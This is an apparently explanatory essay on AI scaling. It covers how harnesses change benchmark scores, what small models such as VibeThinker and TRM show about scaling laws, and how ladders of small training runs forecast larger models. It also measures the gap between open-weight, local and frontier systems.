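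A good harness can greatly improve a model's results. Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison includes a system that one engineer, Jeremy Berman, built around Grok 4. It raised Grok 4's score from 66.7% to 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 16.0% to 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, an improvement that might otherwise have required a new model. But the system's embodied compute includes Grok 4's training, the largest run on Epoch AI's list.

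The company Poetiq similarly used Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that proposes, checks and revises solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2025) reports that this loop reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best commercial model without such a loop scored 37.6%. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored about 31% at less than a dollar per puzzle. The loop cost about $31 per puzzle, so some of the gain came from using far more compute to answer.

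Developers can measure how much of such a system's ability comes from their own work with two tests. The first runs the frontier model without the harness, on the same budget of tokens and attempts. If the bare model does nearly as well, the harness added little. The second runs the harness with a small open model in place of the frontier one. If the score collapses, the system depended on the scale of the large model. A home-made architecture would be evidence against the need for scale only if it did well with a model that took little compute to train.

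### What one success establishes

When a small system succeeds at a task, it puts an upper limit on the resources the task needs. VibeThinker-3B shows that 3 billion parameters are enough for competition mathematics at the level of the best models of 2025, so such reasoning does not need hundreds of billions of parameters, as some had assumed. The model's weak science score does not change this result. The result also matters in practice, because a model of that size can run on a laptop.

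Cheap reproductions of GPT-2 also show that the $43,000 OpenAI spent reflected the methods and chips of 2019, not the minimum cost of the model's abilities. Current frontier models surely cost more than the minimum too. This doesn't mean a company could have trained GPT-2 for $73 in 2019, because much of the saving comes from seven years of other people's research and better chips.

A small system can also show that a benchmark was easier than people thought. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that trains on one puzzle at a time, solves about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 without pretraining or outside data, according to ARC Prize. A language model's score of 20% on that test is therefore poor evidence of general reasoning ability. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, however, frontier models score 70% to 80% and the small networks are still in single digits, according to *ARC-AGI and Small Models*.

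The same doubt applies to programming contests. VibeThinker-3B solved 96% of recent LeetCode problems on the first submission, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.6. Few programmers would conclude from this that the 3-billion-parameter model is the better assistant for a large software project. It probably scored higher because its developers concentrated on the narrow skill that short, self-contained problems test.

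### What would count against scaling

Suppose a small system with a new recipe reaches a reducible loss of 0.50 with 10²⁰ FLOP. The table shows what its loss would be with 10,000 times as much compute under four scaling exponents.

| Exponent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss at 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The original result fits all four cases equally well. In the first, extra compute is useless, and in the last, it removes 94% of the remaining reducible loss.

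A single model can contradict a fitted scaling law, but only if it uses the same recipe and kind of text as the models behind the law. The Chinchilla formula, for instance, puts the lowest possible loss of a 1-billion-parameter model slightly above 2. If someone trained such a model with DeepMind's recipe and measured a loss of 1.90 on the same kind of text, the formula would be wrong. None of the systems above tests the formula this way, because each used its own recipe.

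It would be more damaging to scaling laws if a recipe stopped improving as its developers scaled it up. TRM lost accuracy with four layers, but it had only 1,000 puzzles to learn from. With so little data, the formula predicts little benefit from a larger network, and overfitting can make the result worse. HRM-Text would provide a better test. Scaling would have failed for that recipe if larger versions, with enough data and proper tuning, stopped improving while their loss was still well above the floor. If the recipe also matched the best transformers across many kinds of task, the failure would matter for general capability.

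Another possible result would undermine forecasts based on compute without contradicting the formulas. Suppose a group trained a model from scratch with 10²² FLOP, used no text from stronger models, and matched Claude Fable 5.2 on a broad set of unfamiliar tasks. More compute might still improve that model, but compute would no longer limit who could build a frontier system, and a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover the model. No known small system comes close to this. The best ones match large models on mathematics and contest programming but trail them on broader tests.

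### Small systems that fail

People who believe in scaling can make the opposite mistake and assume that a home-built assistant gives foolish answers because it needed more compute. The cause may instead be poor data, a bad learning rate or a fault in its code. To blame its size, they would have to show that a larger version with the same recipe does better.

The puzzle networks show how misleading a failure can be about the effect of size. A plain network with 27 million parameters solved none of the hard Sudokus, while a TRM variant with 5 million solved 87% of them. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, also solved none, but its developers had not trained it for the task, so its failure does not refute scaling. HRM-Text's developers found that TRM became unstable at 1 billion parameters when they cut its recursion to save compute. A smaller version with more recursion trained steadily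 and did better, so a reader who saw only the unstable run could have blamed size for what was mostly a design problem.

VibeThinker's base model solved fewer than 7% of the AIME 2024 problems, but the same network solved 80% of them after better training. Before that result, it would have been easy to make a similar mistake about mathematics and conclude from the low score that 1.5 billion parameters were too few.

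## What a series of small training runs can show

Researchers had to train a second model differently to learn why VibeThinker's base model and the unstable TRM did badly. They can plan such comparisons in advance with a ladder, a series of models trained with one recipe at increasing scale. Unlike a single demonstration, a ladder gives enough points to estimate the slope of a scaling curve. The fitted curve predicts the loss of a larger model not yet trained, and other people can check that prediction.

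### From small runs to a forecast

An experimenter builds and tests a ladder in six steps:

1. Fix the recipe, including a rule for every setting that has to change with scale.
2. Choose several amounts of compute, usually a constant factor apart, and train models at each.
3. Tune the settings at every scale, so that each loss is close to the best the recipe can reach there.
4. Fit a curve to the best losses.
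5. Use the curve to forecast the loss of a larger run, and publish the forecast.
6. Train the larger model and compare.

A training recipe still counts as fixed if a setting changes as models grow, as long as the rule for changing it stays the same. In the Delphi recipe from Marin Community, one such rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference value of 2.5 billion. Other things being equal, training on ten times as many tokens halves the learning rate.

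Suppose three training runs, each using ten times the compute of the last, reach losses of 4.000, 3.416 and 3.002. If loss follows E + kC^(−a), every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss, kC^(−a), by 10^(−a), so successive drops in loss shrink by the same factor. The drops here are 0.584 and 0.414. Their ratio is 1.41, or 10^0.15, so the exponent a is 0.15. The next tenfold increase should lower the loss by 0.414/1.41, or 0.29, to 2.71.

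The second row of the table shows what happens if the experimenter tunes the smallest model slightly badly and measures 4.05 instead of 4.00. The first three columns are measurements and the rest are forecasts.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models well tuned | 4.00 | 3.42 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
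| Smallest model badly tuned | 4.05 | 3.42 | 3.00 | 2.73 | 2.32 | 2.23 |

The mistake raises the fitted exponent from 0.15 to 0.19, which makes scale seem to help more over the measured range than it does. It also raises the estimated floor, so the curve underestimates how well very large runs will perform. At 1,000 units, the forecast is off by only 0.02, so a test there might not reveal the problem.

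### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI used a series of small training runs to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way. None of them used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the largest of these runs took at most about 2 × 10²¹, which a university could afford. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after it started training GPT-4, without using any partial results, and the model's final loss was very close to it.

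The company also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, using a benchmark called HumanEval. It fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−(average of ln p) = αC^(−k)

For each problem, p is the share of a model's attempts that succeed, and α and k are fitted constants. The logarithm makes early progress visible, since an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. But measuring a success rate of 0.1% takes thousands of attempts, and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It registered its forecasts before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

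Hindsight Neglect, another task, shows how a forecast from small models can go wrong. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible when its outcome is misleading. Earlier models had become less accurate at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The loss forecast is strong evidence that one curve can hold over a factor of 10,000 in compute, compared with 300 in the Delphi forecast. Outsiders can't repeat the fit, though, because OpenAI gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and did not disclose the model's size or training data. The programming forecast was easier than forecasting a new ability, because it covered only problems that the small models sometimes solved.

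### Why small models need more tuning

A series of training runs takes little compute only if small models give reliable results, and earlier researchers had found that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer often do not hold up. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace the problem to poor tuning. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, all trained on the same collection of educational web pages. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to choose their methods and kept models with 268 million for the final test.

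For each run, the team picked random values for seven settings, including the learning rate, warmup length and batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update). The quality of the scaling law depended on how many combinations they tried.

| Combinations tried at each scale | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible law |
| 16 | too much noise to estimate a law |
| 64 | a clear law, but imprecise forecasts |
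| 256 | accurate forecasts |

Other choices mattered less. Two of them improved a law that was already recognisable. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%, and choosing the best settings separately for each amount of text cut it by 50%. The way of counting parameters hardly affected these forecasts, although it had helped to explain the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 laws.

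Small models need more tries because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. Lourie and colleagues measured loss in bits per character, which adjusts for differences between tokenizers. They found that 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. These shares give the following chances of finding at least one such combination.

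| Combinations tried | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters | 28% | 73% | 99.5% |
| 134 million parameters | 73% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

With four tries, the larger model will probably get a good result and the smaller one probably won't. That is the mistake in the second row of the earlier forecasting table. A gap of 0.1 bits is also too large for a precise fit, so even 64 tries were not enough.

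Getting closer to the best loss is harder when more settings matter. Near the best combination, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. If γ settings matter independently, the share of random combinations within ε of the best loss is therefore proportional to ε^(γ/2), and the expected gap from the best loss after M tries shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Four times as many tries halve the gap when γ = 4 and cut it to a sixteenth when γ = 1. The team estimates that γ falls to about one as models grow. Its experiments establish this pattern but not its cause.

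The figure of 256 depends on how widely the team searched. They tried learning rates across a ten-thousandfold range, so someone who starts from a well-tested recipe and searches near its settings would probably need fewer tries. That isn't possible with a new architecture, because nobody knows which settings work well for it.

Very long extrapolations are risky even with careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of their runs. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales because their estimates of the floor varied widely. If researchers compare two recipes by extending their curves far enough, the result depends mainly on the estimated floors, which are poorly measured.

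The team's own test case shows the danger. They compared putting a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, before each main step ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Researchers had taken almost three years to settle on pre-norm. Pre-norm also did better in the team's small models over the measured range. When the team extended the curves with a separate floor for each design, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm eventually, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. The team favoured pre-norm because of the results near the data and because post-norm was harder to tune. They already knew the field had chosen pre-norm, so the method still needs a test on an open question.

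### Tasks that small models cannot do

Accuracy is harder to forecast than loss, because small models often score close to zero. Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy directly to compute, using only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance. Their forecasts for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute were off by 2 points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

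On several benchmarks, many of the Delphi models score too low for this method. Their compute budgets run from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and the largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens. Marin Community reports that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even though the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. The group forecasts that probability from compute, then converts it into accuracy using a curve fitted to other developers' models. This brings in models trained with different recipes, which a ladder is meant to avoid.

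van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead. They give a model help with each problem and vary the amount, H, from zero upwards. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger teacher model influence the choice of each token.

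With half of the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without hints, those below 10²² FLOP scored 2% or less. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the amount of compute, so the team fitted one formula to both. Its simplest form is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and the three β values are fitted constants. The version the team used for its forecasts adds a floor and a ceiling. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, raising H from 0 to 0.5 adds 4 to the exponent, the same as two tenfold increases in compute. A 10²⁰ FLOP model with that much help should score the same as a 10²² FLOP model with none. Small models' scores with hints therefore help predict larger models' scores without them, and setting H to zero gives the forecast.

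The table compares this method with an ordinary curve fitted only to the unhinted scores of the same small models. Errors are in percentage points. AIME is the mathematics competition from the VibeThinker results.

| Forecast | True score | Error with hints | Error without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi at 10²³ FLOP on GSM8K, from runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP | 25.9% | within 3 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B on AIME, from the two smallest models | 12% | 3.0 | 88.2 |
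| Median over all families and benchmarks | – | 4.3 | 21 |

In the second row, the ordinary method predicted a score near 100%, because two scores close to zero do little to constrain a curve. Adding larger models to the fit did not always help. On Delphi, the ordinary forecast was still off by 12 points when it included runs of up to 10²² FLOP.

The Delphi result in the table depended on a strong teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the full solution. Judging by its published size and amount of training text, the teacher took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, seven times as much as the model whose score the team was predicting. Masking and truncation need only worked solutions, but when the team extrapolated beyond a factor of ten on Delphi, masking gave forecasts that were far too low and truncation gave forecasts that were far too high. Averaging the two cancelled much of the error.

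Repeating training runs also made the forecasts more accurate. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra models so that every Delphi budget below 10²³ FLOP had three models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The average error across nine forecasts was 3.3 points with all the seeds and 10.2 points with only the original seed at each budget.

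The gap between the two methods is large partly because of the comparisons the team chose. The team left out cases in which every model scored above zero, where an ordinary curve would have done better, and did not compare hints with the strongest existing methods. Delphi is the only true ladder among the five model families, since the others did not share one fixed set of training data. The largest Delphi model already existed, so this forecast was retrospective, unlike the group's registered forecast of the model's loss. The method should next be tested on a model that nobody has trained yet.

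### What ladders do not yet cover

Hints don't help with every task. Most Delphi models scored 12% or less on GSM8K even when the truncated solution left out only the final answer, because they were too weak to use the hint. Hinting also requires correct worked solutions, which are hard to get for problems that the best models can barely solve.

No one has yet published reinforcement learning results across a series of models of different sizes trained with one recipe. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* describes reinforcement learning on the largest Delphi model, which raised its reward on hard mathematics problems from about 4% to 29%. A single run doesn't show how the gain depends on scale. Training the smaller models the same way would be difficult, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from. Easier problems would help, but the experimenter would then have to show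 that the results also hold for hard ones.

Long tasks have a similar problem. A small model working as an agent may fail at the first step, so researchers can't see how it would handle the fiftieth. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they have not tested this.

Even within pretraining, the largest runs in a series must be big enough to support the forecast. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* uses a series of small runs to study midtraining, a stage near the end of pretraining that uses selected text, and forecasts runs of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. The forecasts get worse when the user removes the largest of the small runs, and the fit fails after further removals. A series would also miss an improvement that appears only at scales above its largest run. Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the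 model, because new training data can change which abilities a model has at a given loss.

The largest Delphi run used about a third as much compute as GPT-3 in 2020, and about a thousandth as much as a current frontier run. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across an even larger gap in compute, so the gap alone does not rule out a useful forecast. But OpenAI forecast only loss, and only for one fixed training recipe, while frontier developers also change their recipes and add much more training after pretraining.

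### A ladder on one graphics card

One person can still test how a training recipe responds to scale at small model sizes. A run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, if tokens grow in proportion to parameters. The plan below uses 20 tokens per parameter and assumes a gaming card sustains 6 × 10¹³ operations per second.

| Parameters | Tokens per run | Runs | Total compute (FLOP) | Time |
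|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 84 million | 256 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 hours |
| 17 million | 340 million | 256 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 days |
| 67 million | 1.3 billion | 64 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 days |
| 268 million | 5.4 billion | 4 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 days |

That is about 15 days for one recipe, or a month to compare two. The smallest models will take longer than the table suggests, because they do too little arithmetic to use a card fully. Lourie and colleagues report that each of their smallest models took less than an hour, so training 256 one at a time could take up to 11 days. The plan puts most of the runs at sizes where each run takes little compute and tuning is hardest. The team recommends this kind of division on mathematical grounds but has not tested it.

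An experimenter could start with less compute by using Delphi, whose training text and models are public. A run at its smallest budget, 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, takes about 14 hours on the same card. The experimenter could train a new design on the same text at the lowest few budgets and compare its losses with the published ones.

For the full ladder, an experimenter with one card should do the following:

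1. Ask a question that the ladder can answer, such as whether a new architecture's advantage over a plain transformer grows or shrinks with compute. Write down which result would count against the expected answer.
2. Start every model from random parameters and use public text. If a stronger model wrote any of the text, say so. Keep some text out of training, and report the loss on it per character or byte.
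3. Give both recipes the same text, the same sizes and the same number of tuning runs. A well-tuned new design will often beat a neglected old one.
4. Draw settings at random from wide ranges. Lourie and colleagues used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, batches of 64 to 4,096 sequences, and a warmup of 0.1% to 12.5% of training. Reduce the learning rate over roughly the last fifth of each run.
5. Check the tuning before fitting anything. If the best learning rate lies at the edge of its range, widen the range. If two random halves of the runs give clearly different curves, run more.
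6. Repeat the best run at each size with at least two other random seeds, and use the spread to set the margin of error.
7. Fit the curve to the three smaller sizes, then publish the forecast for 268 million parameters, its margin of error and the code, with a date that others can verify.
8. Train the largest models, starting from the best settings at 67 million parameters. Report the error as a share of the estimated reducible loss as well as of the total.
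9. Treat benchmark scores as secondary. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on one science test varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 saved versions. Use tests on which small models beat chance, average the scores of several late versions, and prefer the probability of the correct answer to plain accuracy.
10. Publish every run, including the failures, with the compute spent on tuning. State the range that the ladder covers, which in this plan is about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, so that someone with more chips can add the next size.

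## How to read the benchmark gap between personal and frontier systems

The gap between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models depends on how you measure it. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was three months behind the frontier on one index and 11 to 12 points behind on another. Most people who want to know how much scale matters treat leaderboard gaps like these as evidence for or against scaling, because training a ladder of models of increasing size takes weeks.

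### Four kinds of gap

People use the word "gap" for at least four quantities:

- the difference in points between two systems' scores on the same date
- the lag, which is the time between a frontier system reaching a score and the other system reaching it
- the difference in cost between two systems that do equally good work
- the difference between the hardest tasks that each system can complete

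A gap in points can change quickly even when one of the two models stays the same. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had expected this to shrink the gap between the best open and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, Kimi again trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had widened because Kimi's competitors released stronger models.

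A weaker system can cost less per task. 송 (2026) reports in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 a task, 2.8 times cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although Kimi was slower and wrote longer answers. Kimi scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and Opus scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). People would probably choose Kimi for work that both models can do, but its lower price doesn't help with work that only Opus can do.

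The hardest of the four tasks is also the most difficult to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that a single index describes the frontier poorly because it combines too many strengths and weaknesses into one number.

The difference in the length of task that two systems can complete can grow even if the lag between them stays constant. By the ECI's launch-time exchange rate, the length of task that frontier systems can complete grows about sevenfold a year. At that rate, a system six months behind can handle tasks about 38% as long. If the frontier system manages 10-hour tasks, the other manages 3.8-hour tasks. A year later, the figures would be 70 and 26 hours. The difference would have grown from about 6 hours to 44, with the same lag and ratio.

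### Why eight points can mean four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 ECI points since January, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier was rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress, but the reported lag was four months. Epoch AI's October 2025 study had the same mismatch, with a gap of 7 points and a lag of three months.

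One cause is that the frontier rises in jumps. These are some of the closed models in Epoch AI's data:

| Release date | Closed model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |

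Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Three days later it trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by 7.8 points, or 6.6 months of progress at 14 points a year. The actual lag was only about five months, measured from when Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi's score. Gemini 3 Pro beat that score by 1.9 points, which add to the gap in points but not to the lag, because the frontier gained them in a single day.

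The larger cause is Epoch AI's definition of catching up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the scores. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it does better in at least 5% of the resamples, even though the closed model is probably somewhat stronger. If Kimi K2.6 counted as level with GPT-5.2 Pro under this rule, despite scoring 2.6 points less, its lag would be only two and a half months, measured from the release of stronger models on 5 February.

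Epoch AI states that the average lag would be six months instead of four if the open model had to score higher. This stricter rule removes most of the mismatch. The remaining month is within the uncertainty about the frontier's speed, since the frontier would gain 8 points in 5.8 months at the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different lags. Six months is the best estimate of how long ago the frontier passed the open model's level, and four months is roughly how long the frontier has been clearly ahead of it. With fewer or noisier benchmarks, the resampled scores would vary more, open models would "match" more of their rivals, and the four-month lag would appear shorter.

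### Open-weight models that need a server

Most published lags describe models that few people could run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,500 gigabytes even at about half a byte each. That is as much memory as 47 top gaming cards have together. A lag for such a model shows how quickly other companies catch up with the frontier, but it is weak evidence about personal systems.

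*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

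The lag depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the model was 64 days behind. The lag then grew by one day every day, although neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 changed. EconoTimes wrote that Kimi had reached the US model's level "within 93 days", but 29 of those days came after the weights were released. Comparing one model's lag at release with another's a month later would therefore be misleading. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day of the period.

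Other measures from 2026 give lags of about two to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed frontier on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 51 against 60. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on two narrower tests, about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly (September) and six to seven months for cybersecurity (October).

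Analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and find that the time roughly halved from one era to the next. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 and 6 months to match two closed models that opened the agent era. But three eras are few data points for a trend, and each new era begins with a new kind of training that has already put the frontier further ahead.

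In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin examined both an index and the individual tests behind it. The average lag across 18 tests stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, so much of the apparent catch-up came from one skill. When the date in the title passed, the best open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

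### Models that fit on one card

The best estimate of the gap for personal systems is still Epoch AI's from August 2025. It covers models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, the RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI reserved some of the card's 32 gigabytes of memory for the text in use and for other software, and assumed that each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, which is typical for parameters rounded to 4 bits. Under these assumptions, the card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

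Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models within the limit and another to the frontier, then measured the average time between them.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In the table, the lag is longest on LM Arena, which has no fixed questions to train on because users ask their own and choose between two anonymous answers. This is consistent with the warning, but users' preferences also depend on style, so tuning is not the only possible explanation.

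The memory limit is also based on only 8,000 tokens of text. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, and Epoch AI estimates that this would more than double the memory needed for the text. The largest model that fits would then have about 25 billion parameters. A user could move part of a larger model into the computer's ordinary memory, but answers would be much slower.

Epoch AI's list has no newer estimate for consumer hardware, but its May 2026 data allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters and would just fit on the card, had an ECI of 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 147.3 in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. The frontier was almost 12 points above Qwen 3.5 Flash in February 2026, which is also ten months of progress at 14 points a year. This is only one model, its ECI interval runs from 141 to 151, and another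 model of the same size may have been better. Still, it suggests that the lag for a single card was near the upper end of the 2025 range.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a newer comparison, lists the best models that an Apple laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory could run. In May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With its weights rounded to 4 bits, the Qwen model takes 15 gigabytes, so it would also fit on a gaming card. The scores come from full-precision versions on servers, and the article estimates that a 4-bit copy loses one to three points.

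The article also reports that the best score rose from 10 to 47 in two years and calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. But the ratio of two index scores doesn't measure a ratio of intelligence, because the zero of the scale is a convention. If Artificial Analysis added 100 to every score, the same progress would be a rise from 110 to 147, or 34%. The data support the narrower conclusion that the best model for the same laptop improved a great deal in two years.

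### Public tests, old tests and distillation

Open models lag further behind on benchmarks whose questions are secret. In a late-May analysis of 17 benchmarks, Ihle (2026) found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI published its four-month average in the same week, so the difference between the two analyses does not come from their dates.

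One explanation is that questions from public tests end up in training data, or that developers train on very similar tasks. Cloutier and colleagues say that developers can easily raise their public test scores this way. Their own experience fits this explanation, since they prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though the open Kimi K3 scores higher on their set of benchmarks. Lambert is more cautious in Interconnects, and presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than US ones do, but calls it naive to explain their success by overfitting, because the models really are strong.

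The private figure could also be too high. Testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. The same fault could also make a model perform worse on a home computer.

Saturated tests make gaps look small. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

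| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 (software attacks) | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |

The models look equal if one reads only the first two rows, and even the Intelligence Index put them only 0.3 points apart, at 60.9 and 61.2. The new tests show a larger difference, but they may exaggerate it because OpenAI chose which results to publish.

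Distillation, or training on a frontier model's answers, helps a follower catch up but cannot by itself put it ahead, because the frontier model has to exist first. 佘 makes this point and also reports that Moonshot denies distillation explains Kimi K3's progress and credits its own architecture and training methods instead. 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because it improved after US companies had strengthened their defences against the practice. That is reasonable evidence against total dependence, but it does not show how much distillation contributed, since answers collected earlier remain useful and no defence blocks every request.

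### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model can change its score by more than a new generation of models does. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. At launch, every frontier system scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

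In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and to condense long histories so they fit in the context window.

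| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% result with the adapter cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% result in the standard harness cost about $26,000. On games the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

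News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. But Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Sol also scores higher with better software. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a threefold gain from keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history. Astra, the newer model, is much better in either harness, but comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the progress.

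ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a customer can get from one company's product. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's objection that no benchmark measures a model apart from its technical set-up. The objection is correct, and it is a good reason to state the set-up with every score.

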